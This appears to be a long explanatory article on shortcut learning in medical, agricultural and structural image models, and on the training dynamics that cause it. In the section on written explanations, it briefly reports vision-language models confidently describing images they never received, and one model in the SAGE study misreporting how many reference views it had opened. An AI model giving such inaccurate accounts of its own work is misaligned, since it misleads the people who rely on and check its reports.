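If 30 of the neighbors share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its center, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple classifier could use Phikon-v2's numbers to identify the center with 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. (The researchers chose patches of regular tissue, and each cancer type came from a different organ, so the task was really to recognize the organ.)

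A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each patch the most common type among its neighbors, so each mistake can be traced to the neighbors that caused it. If centers had no influence, about 20% of those neighbors would have come from the patch's own center. For Phikon-v2's closest neighbors, the share was above 95%. This is better evidence than the 99% because it links the center to actual errors. But the result depends on the classifier. Nearest neighbors use all the numbers a model produces for a patch, and a trained classifier might learn to ignore those that mostly reflect the center.

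A larger version of this test, called PathoROB, appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. It contains about 100,000 patches in 28 biological classes from 34 centers, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it. All 20 foundation models fell short of full robustness, and classifiers could identify the hospital with 88–98% accuracy from the numbers the models produced. In one example, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate tissue from that hospital with health. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB's revised index, which has a maximum of 1. Models trained on more data tended to do better. Aignostics, a company that helped build the benchmark, also uses it to promote its own model, but other researchers have found hospital traces too.

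The most recent results are better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reports that further training raised the index of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, and that the scores converged at about 0.9. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes a test in which researchers deliberately varied the dyeing and scanning of soft-tissue tumor slides. Several foundation models still performed well, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied dyes. But *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* found that a model's robustness to changes in H&E, the standard pink and purple dyes, was only partly related to its overall performance, so buyers can't infer robustness from accuracy.

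### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. On an X-ray, the drain is usually easier to see than the thin edge of the collapsed lung, and it is there because someone has already made the diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the problem using a network that reproduced a well-known chest X-ray model trained on the NIH archive. A radiologist reviewed the images the network had misclassified. Many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

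A chest drain, which treats pneumothorax, was present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. When the network flagged an image, it was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without. This second gap is weaker evidence that the network relied on drains, because untreated cases were rarer in this archive, and a larger share of flags are false when a condition is rarer, even for a model that ignores drains.

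Untreated patients need the model most. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is usually out of danger and has a doctor who already knows about the collapsed lung. If a hospital uses the model to move urgent X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue, and the model responds mainly to drains, it will put treated patients first and leave some undiagnosed ones waiting. The hospital may also trust the model more than it should because of its good overall score.

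An external test might not reveal that a model relies on chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a model relying on common medical practice could perform well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use. Testers have to score treated and untreated patients separately to expose the problem, as with stained and clean roofs.

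The study doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, and nobody edited the drains out of the images to see whether the scores fell. The overall AUC of 0.87 is also lower than the AUCs for the two groups imply. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same patients without pneumothorax, an 80–20 mix of 0.94 and 0.77 would give 0.91. The comparison groups may have differed, so it is more certain that the network did better on patients with drains than how much better it did.

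### Ink on the skin

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg tested whether surgical ink misleads a skin cancer model. They took a network that European regulators had already approved as a medical device and tested it on magnified images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink.

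Without ink, the network correctly classified 90 of the 107 moles as benign. With ink, it classified only 49 correctly, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images, the network correctly classified 104 moles and still detected every melanoma. This was better than its result on the original images without ink, perhaps because cropping also removed other misleading features around the moles, or because the closer view helped. According to Healio (2019), Winkler and colleagues concluded that the markings significantly interfered with the network's diagnosis of moles.

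The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles. But many moles now scored above the fixed threshold at which the network flagged a lesion as melanoma, a harm that the AUC alone doesn't show. In a clinic, doctors might mark some moles and not others, which would probably make the ranking less accurate than it was here.

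The experiment shows that ink changed the network's output, and few of the other studies show cause and effect so clearly. It doesn't show where the network learned to respond to ink or how common marked moles are in practice, and 23 melanomas are too few to measure small changes in how many the network detects.

Later work on skin models has found other weaknesses. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* compares magnified images with ordinary close-up photographs of 350 skin lesions. The network, which was trained on magnified images, correctly classified 79.7% of the lesions from magnified images and 68.9% from close-ups. It missed 8 of 106 melanomas in the magnified images and 38 in the close-ups. This serious drop could easily come from the loss of fine detail, so it is not evidence of a shortcut.

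### The patient and the paperwork

Some misleading cues come from the patient's body or from decisions that hospital staff made before the scan. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) is the main investigation of these cues, led by Badgeley, who also co-wrote the pneumonia study. The team trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits, and 14 facts about how the hospital had handled the case. The networks could predict all of them to some extent. They identified the scanner model almost perfectly, and they predicted whether a doctor had marked the order "priority" (an AUC of 0.79) about as well as they detected a fracture (0.78).

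To find out how much the fracture network depended on such information, the team tested it on patients selected so that those with and without fractures were alike in traits such as age and sex. The AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the groups on how the hospital handled their cases, including the scanner and the priority mark, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The network seems to have learned who gets hip fractures and how hospitals handle them, and very little about what a fracture looks like.

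Other hip fracture networks perform much better. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined one from Adelaide that had an AUC of 0.994 and detected 98% of fractures, though only 90% of the subtle ones. They don't report a test balanced in the same way, so it isn't clear how well the network would perform on one. But fractures are visible in most of these images, and Badgeley's results don't rule out that a network can learn to detect them.

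Using a patient's traits can be reasonable. An 85-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to have broken a hip in a fall, and a doctor would take that into account. But the doctor already knows the patient's age, so a score that also reflects age can lead the doctor to count it twice. If 5% of patients have a fracture and being old triples the odds, the doctor should start from a probability of about 14% for an old patient. A doctor who then treats the model's score as a separate finding may triple the odds again and reach 32% without having learned anything about the bone. Using a priority mark is worse, since the mark records a doctor's own suspicion. When a model reports a high risk because it detected the mark, its score repeats that suspicion but looks like new evidence.

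### Information that a model could use but may not

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can also predict patients' self-reported race, which doctors can't see in the images. They trained networks on several kinds of images and tested them on data from other institutions as well. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and it was 0.81 for mammograms. Obvious explanations didn't account for this; body mass index, for example, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55.

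The finding worried many people, because a model could use race to make a diagnosis without anyone noticing. But the networks in this study were trained to predict race, so their success shows only that the images contain information about it. A network trained to find pneumonia might not use that information. Similarly, a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can show what information is present there but not whether the model uses it. The center predictions for the pathology models came from probes.

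Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, describe earlier work which found that medical models often contain information about age or sex, but that this doesn't always lead to unfair predictions. They also report that some Alzheimer's models they had studied did use sex and race as shortcuts. Whether a model does so seems to depend largely on its training data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, varied how strongly a misleading trait was linked to the diagnosis. In one task, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the trait was the patient's sex. Models relied on the trait more when the link in the training data was stronger, which matches what Zech and colleagues had found for hospitals.

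Using race as evidence is harder to justify than using age. Race may correlate with real differences in risk, but it also correlates with access to care. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the labels will make that group look healthier than it is, and a model that can identify the group will learn to repeat the mistake. Correcting this requires a reference measurement for patients whom doctors had considered healthy.

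### A trial that followed the patients

Most medical models never get a test of that kind, and many don't even get an external one. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%). Only ten reported how uncertain the models were or whether their stated probabilities were accurate. There is little public evidence on whether the products hospitals use today rely on drains, scanners or similar cues. The approved skin network from 2019 is one of the few that outsiders have tested for this.

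Breast cancer screening has some of the best evidence that a medical imaging model can help patients anyway. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI system that scored each mammogram for risk and helped decide whether it needed one reader or two.

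The researchers then followed the women to see who developed cancer before the next screening. This makes the trial much more informative than a comparison with radiologists' opinions, because a cancer that everyone missed on the mammogram would still be counted as a miss once it was diagnosed. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

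The trial doesn't show which features the AI system uses. It may well respond to signs of risk, such as dense breast tissue, in addition to tumors. But it can't have relied mainly on marks left by earlier diagnosis or treatment, as the pneumothorax model may have, because doctors didn't yet know about the cancers it helped find. Random assignment also made the two groups of women similar in age and other risk factors, so one group being healthier can't easily explain the result.

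A proxy that worked in Sweden could still fail elsewhere, so a country with different mammography machines, or where women attend screening less regularly, would need its own check. The trial also tested radiologists and software working together. Radiologists can dismiss a scar or skin fold that the software highlights, so the trial doesn't show how well the software would do without them.

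## Do general vision-language models judge condition from the image?

Most of the models described so far did one job each, but a general vision-language model can judge a roof, a leaf or an X-ray without special training for any of them. Its developers trained it on a wide variety of pictures and text, so one hospital's scanner or one technician's gray paper is less likely to dominate what it learned. But it also receives a question, which can give away the answer. "What damage does this roof have?" implies that there is some. If the question adds that the house is 25 years old and the attic leaks, anyone could guess that the roof is failing without looking at the photograph. A list of options narrows the answer further, and a model with no other clue can choose the most common answer.

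### Medical questions without the pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from six benchmarks without the images and videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy with the images and videos. The team also trained a small text-only language model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

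The 70–80% includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options each, random guessing would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, so without the images it kept two-thirds of its accuracy but only about half of its lead over guessing. Gemini-3-Pro scored 77.8% with the images and 37.9% without them, so the images helped it a lot.

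These results are strong evidence about the benchmarks but weaker evidence about the models. If a model can answer many of the questions from the text alone, a high score doesn't establish that it can read a scan. But the same model may still use the image when it has one.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 setups of openly available models on six medical question sets, withholding parts of the input to separate the possible sources of an answer. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% with only the image and options, and 29.7% with only the options. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, which hinted at the answer. Evening out the wording lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

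Careful benchmark design can greatly reduce how often models answer correctly without the image. *NeuroQA* (2026), a brain MRI benchmark, reports a text-only accuracy of 44.6%, just 5.1 points above chance. But clinicians averaged only 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so people may be unable to answer many of them from the scans. Text-only accuracy is also close to chance on *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025). Without the image, MedGemma-4B, a medical model, almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it scored very high on normal cases and very low on abnormal ones.

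A model that scores very low without the image may be correctly refusing to guess. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without the images, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

Filtering out the questions that models can answer from text creates a different problem. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. But the filter also removed questions that the models had simply guessed correctly. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would therefore score 0% on the remaining questions, rather than the 20% expected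 by chance. The filtered score can help compare those three models, but it doesn't measure how well any of them reads a microscope image.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Changing the image while keeping the question tests the model more directly. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays. Whenever a model answered correctly, they swapped in another patient's X-ray, once with the same label for that finding and once with the opposite label. An ideal model would change its answer whenever the label was opposite, and only then.

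| Model | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answer for a new image about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. The other three models used the X-ray, but kept about half of their answers when the label was reversed.

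Those three models may have misread the image half the time rather than ignored it. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a classifier that receives only the X-ray, so it can't rely on a question. It changed just 60% of its correct answers when the label was reversed. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since they come largely from radiologists' reports.

Ordinary accuracy did not show these differences. MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image, scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, above both LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, but always answering yes would have scored 100%. In a balanced test of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

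### Crops in 372 datasets

In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested how much the form of the question affects the results. The 2026 revision covers eight models whose weights anyone can download. The tasks were to classify crop diseases, pest damage, species and ripeness, to locate objects in pictures, and to answer questions about the pictures.

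For classification, the researchers asked about each picture in three ways: with options from the same dataset (often other diseases of the same crop), with options from other datasets, and with no options. For comparison, they trained YOLO11, a small conventional vision model, on ten labeled images per class.

| Task | Best general model | YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify, options from other datasets | 54.9% (Gemma-4-31B) | 77.3% |
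| Classify, options from the same dataset | 49.7% (Muse-Glimmer-30B) | 77.3% |
| Classify, no options | 35.6% (Muse-Glimmer-30B) | 77.3% |
| Locate objects | 24.7% (Qwen3.8-27B) | 37.5% |

Each model's accuracy was 12 to 28 points lower without answer options than with options from other datasets. A farmer who photographs a sick plant usually has no list of options, so the lower scores are closer to real use. Some of the drop, though, comes from having to produce the correct name. Without options, the models averaged 14.6% on species, while YOLO11 scored 79.5%, so the pictures contained enough information to tell the species apart. Some datasets also use abbreviations or codes as class names, which no one could produce from a picture.

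In 30% of the multiple-choice questions, the researchers removed the correct class and "None of the above" became the right answer. With options from the same dataset, models chose a wrong class on 32% to 60% of these questions, and five of the eight did so more often than they chose "None of the above". Options from other datasets made most models reject the list more often, but they also rejected it more often when it contained the right answer. A model that rejects lists freely can look better or worse depending on how the test is built:

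accuracy = r × (accuracy when the answer is missing) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is listed)

Here r is the share of questions with the answer missing. With options from other datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 66.5% on those questions and 29.8% on the others. Its overall accuracy is about 41% when r is 30% and would be about 48% if r were 50%, even though its accuracy on each kind of question would be the same.

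YOLO11's lead is large, but it had the advantage of training on images from the same collections as the test images. The general models weren't trained on these collections for the test. Like the PlantVillage networks, YOLO11 may have learned each collection's backgrounds and lighting as well as its diseases, so its 77.3% may not carry over to a new farm. Ranario and colleagues also note that they didn't fine-tune the general models on the same few images, which might have closed the gap, and they tested no closed models.

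### Giving the model a field guide

*SAGE* (2026) tests whether better information helps a model diagnose plant disease. Claude Sonnet diagnosed a leaf or other plant part by choosing from a list of possible diseases. In some tests, it could also read descriptions of symptoms, look at up to eight labeled reference images, or do both. The descriptions came from the web, mostly from university farm advisers, and an expert helped check samples of them.

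| Crop (test images) | Disease names only | With descriptions | With reference images | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean (74) | 31.1% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Corn (88) | 42.0% | 51.1% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| Tomato (88) | 52.3% | 52.3% | 67.0% | 76.1% |
| Mango (40) | 92.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points when models had both the reference images and the descriptions. The paper's summary attributes this gain to symptom knowledge, but the reference images alone added 10.0 points. Adding the descriptions raised accuracy by another 6.2 points, or 19 more correct diagnoses out of 290.

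Even that result may overstate the model's performance. Before the test, a vision-language model had discarded pictures that didn't match the symptom descriptions, so the remaining pictures fit the descriptions unusually well. The reference and test images also came from the same pool, which includes PlantVillage, so the model could sometimes have matched a background instead of a symptom. The approach is still sensible, because it gives the model evidence about how diseases differ and a grower can check the descriptions against their sources.

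### Damage to buildings

Tests on structures mostly measure whether models recognize visible damage. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Opus-4.1 on 1,488 photographs of building exteriors. The models were good at naming defects and describing how they related to each other, but poor at marking their exact locations. One defect category is "surface stain", and a model gets credit for finding a stain whether or not the wall behind it is sound.

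*CivilBench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discarded image questions that could be answered correctly without the picture, and engineers checked the rest. On 286 questions about damage, materials and location, with four options each, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 60.5%, GPT-4.1 59.1% and GPT-5 55.6%. The models did much better on questions about hazards, causes and repairs. GPT-5 and the far smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B both scored 88.3% on those, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 47.9% on the first set. It seems unlikely that a model would understand why a structure failed so much better than it could see the damage. Yuan and colleagues suggest that general knowledge and the wording helped, which would mean that their filter missed some questions.

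These models are no longer the strongest available, and there appears to be no comparable public test of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on structural damage. *DisasterInsight* (2026) found a similar pattern in satellite-style assessments, where models were better at recognizing visible damage than at identifying a building's use or which building needed help first. In *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery*, a model often couldn't tell a clear windowpane from a broken one, and roof overhangs and plants hid other damage.

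### How often current models misread a picture

Newer models still make perceptual mistakes on easy pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 9% of answers were wrong, and 73% of the wrong ones came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, and classification by a second model gave 72%. This share depends partly on the mix of questions, since 58% included images and the designers had chosen questions that earlier models sometimes failed.

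GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four closely related versions, and the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four in a group correctly four times in a row. For the vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 90.2% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 62.4%. This consistency would matter to an insurer that runs a model on thousands of roofs, though shingles are harder to judge than the test's mugs and neon signs.

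More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

A model that miscounts the lifted shingles on a roof is misperceiving the right evidence, not taking a shortcut. Kelly and colleagues also found a smaller group of errors that resemble shortcuts. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that the researchers had changed.

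### Does a written explanation show what the model used?

A general model can give a written reason for its judgment, which a simple classifier can't. It might write that a roof is failing because shingles have lifted near the chimney. An inspector can then check the shingles, but the model may not have based its judgment on them.

The plainest evidence comes from models that described images they never received. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. The models' explanations looked no different from those they wrote about real images.

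Even when an explanation mentions something that is in the picture, the answer may not depend on it. Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 medical images. Some models had often mentioned the hints but lost little accuracy without them. For GPT-5.4-mini, only 14.3% of the answers that appeared to use a hint went from right to wrong when it was removed. The explanation and the final answer can also disagree. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 failures on simple text tasks, mostly by smaller models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different one.

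A model trained on good explanations still may not judge condition from the image. *AgriChain* (Mahmood, Yu and Anwer, 2026) trained a small model on leaf pictures with explanations that GPT-4o drafted and an agricultural engineer corrected. The model scored 73.1%, against 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training. But GPT-4o's prompt included the disease label, so it was justifying a diagnosis it had been given. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same pictures and labels without explanations, so the gain may have come from the labels alone.

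*SAGE* records which reference images the model opened as well as what it wrote. This log is better evidence than the model's explanation because it lists actions. In one published example, the model named the correct disease, frogeye leaf spot, before opening any reference images. It then looked through the references and reported a strong match. It also wrote that it had used all eight permitted views, but the log lists nine. The references may have confirmed the diagnosis, but the record doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without them.

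## Why does training favor the easy sign?

The sugar beet network relied on the agar under infected leaf discs even when the leaf had obvious spots. A model can depend on a proxy like this even though the same image contains a better feature. One reason is that training favors features that are easy for the network to extract, as well as features that predict the label well.

### Predictive features and available features

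*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two qualities predictivity and availability. In a task with two classes, *predictivity* is the share of examples in which a feature points to the correct label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. A lifted shingle may predict failure better than a stain, but its edge covers a few pixels, while a stain can darken half the roof.

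One experiment tested whether size matters, using images that contained a circle and a square, with the color of each shape giving evidence about the class. When the two shapes were equally predictive, a standard convolutional network relied more on the circle as its size relative to the square increased. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even if the circle was less predictive than the square.

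The same thing happened with more natural pictures. In Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its color raised accuracy there. Neither edit changed how often the background matched the label, so this is good evidence that availability has an effect of its own.

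Availability is harder to define, though. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions of an easy feature, including coarse patterns and features that a simple classifier can read from an untrained network. Availability is also hard to separate in practice from how well a feature predicts the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label.

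### One step of training

A small invented example shows how an easy feature gets ahead. Give each roof a label *y*, which is +1 if the roof is failing and −1 if it is sound. The true feature always has the same sign as the label and a size of 0.5, so it is +0.5 on failing roofs and −0.5 on sound ones. The proxy has a size of 2 but matches the label's sign on only 95% of roofs. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

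output = (true weight × true feature) + (proxy weight × proxy)

A positive output means "failing". Training reduces the logistic loss, which for one roof is

loss = log(1 + e^(−*y* × output))

The loss is small when the output is large and has the correct sign. How hard a roof pushes on the weights depends on its error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label:

error = 1 / (1 + e^(*y* × output))

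Both weights start at zero, so every output is 0 and every error is 0.5. The gradient for a weight, which sets how far it moves, is the average of error × label × feature. (Strictly, the gradient has the opposite sign, and training moves against it.) The magnitudes are:

true feature: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

proxy: 0.5 × 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.9

With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.25 and 0.9. On a roof where the proxy agrees with the label, the true feature contributes 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to the output and the proxy contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, or 14.4 times as much. The gap is this large because a feature's size scales both the gradient that sets its weight and its contribution to the output. If the two features had been the same size, the true feature would have contributed slightly more.

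This early lead slows the learning of the true feature. On the 95% of roofs where the proxy is right, the error has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.13. The model gets these roofs right by relying on the proxy, but the loss depends only on the model's output, so these roofs now do little to increase the true feature's weight. The gradient for that weight falls to 0.08 after one step and to about 0.045 after ten, less than a fifth of its starting value.

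Researchers call this *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a small network that sorts points on a plane. When a slight shift in the points made it possible to separate the classes by the horizontal direction alone, the network stopped using the vertical one.

### What longer training can change

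In the roof example, longer training fixes the problem. After ten steps, about half of the remaining gradient on the true feature comes from the 5% of roofs where the proxy is wrong. The model's errors on these roofs stay large until the true feature outweighs the proxy, which takes roughly 95 steps. From then on the model classifies every roof correctly, which it would have done after one step if it had been trained on the true feature alone.

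If the proxy matched the label on every training roof, longer training would not help. Both weights would always be updated from the same errors, so the proxy would still contribute 16 times as much as the true feature.

Even with exceptions in the training data, a model may not learn the true feature, because it can memorize the exceptions using irrelevant details in the photographs. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a model much like the one above, but with 298 noise inputs added. The true feature had a size of 1 and was always right, while the proxy had a size of 10 and was right 90% of the time. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the proxy was right only 10% of the time. It had used the noise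 to fit the training exceptions, which didn't help it with new ones.

Puli and colleagues trace this to a preference for large margins. An example's *margin* is its label times the model's output, so it is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, long training with logistic loss moves it toward the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A proxy of size 10 can produce that margin with a weight of 0.1, while a true feature of size 1 needs a weight of 1. Fitting the exceptions through noise inputs adds to the weights, but Puli and colleagues prove that the model still depends more on the proxy than on the true feature if the proxy is large enough, the exceptions are few and the noise inputs are many.

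This also helps explain why Hermann and colleagues found little bias toward available features in linear models, which might seem to contradict the roof example. Their synthetic data had only two features and no noise, and in such a setting the proxy's lead can be temporary. Adding a single nonlinear layer produced a clear bias, and deeper networks were more biased. Practical networks have many such layers.

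### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy because the rule for using it is simple. Standard training tends to find simple rules, which is called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between two classes needs. Its example is telling white swans from bears. A rule based on color is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule based on shape is complicated but nearly always right.

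In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digits. Shuffling the digits among the pictures reduced performance to chance, and shuffling the vehicles made no difference.

In a synthetic dataset, the networks relied only on the simplest feature, even though it could support at most 95% accuracy and the more complex ones could support 100%. A shortcut can therefore lower a model's accuracy on data from its own source, as well as on data from elsewhere.

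The evidence for such extreme neglect comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers used partly synthetic images because features have no general, rigorous definition. A roof photograph can't be split into a stain half and a shingle half. If several overlapping signs each predicted failure somewhat, a network would probably use a mixture of them.

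### Equal scores, different behavior

Availability and simplicity tend to push every training run the same way, but chance also plays a part. *Underspecification* means that the data and training method leave open which of many equally accurate models will result. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on the test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

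They also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. The copies differed more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed for the new one. Neither test shows which features each copy used.

### Making the cue unreliable early on

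If a proxy's early lead matters, making the proxy unreliable at the start of training should make the network rely on it less. In the roof example, a proxy that matched the label only half the time would have a first gradient of zero. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* tests this idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers laid an artificial texture over each photograph and varied how often it matched the class in the first stage of training. They then trained the networks further on pictures whose texture matched the class very reliably. The table gives accuracy on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class, averaged over two convolutional networks.

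| Texture matched class in early training | Before further training | After 1 more pass | After 48 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Models trained on pictures with an unreliable texture relied on it less, but one pass through the new data removed most of the benefit. A company that buys a carefully trained model could undo that training in the same way by adapting the model to its own biased pictures. Degrading the pictures gave no protection when the texture still matched the label every time.

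Real stains and scanner marks are less uniform than these overlays and rarely match the label perfectly. The collapse may therefore happen at a different speed on real images, though probably in the same direction.

### Network design and learning rate

Studies disagree about which network designs are most susceptible. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) trained networks on pictures with a small white square in a different place for each class, then tested them on pictures without the square. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy, and transformers that receive explicit information about position lost the most. The paper's abstract says that transformers without this information almost entirely ignore the real image, but its results put them close to the convolutional networks.

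The networks rank differently when the cue changes. In the early-cue experiments, some networks first trained on handwritten digits whose texture always matched the digit. When the texture was later wrong, a small network built on attention, the main mechanism in transformers, was right 48% of the time, and a small convolutional network 3%. Transformers also did better than convolutional networks on potato leaves photographed outdoors. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), which uses natural pictures without planted cues, found the strongest tendency to rely on shortcuts in a hybrid of the two designs. A cue's availability seems to depend on the network as well as the image. A network that receives positions directly can easily use a square's location, but we can't infer much from that about how it will handle texture.

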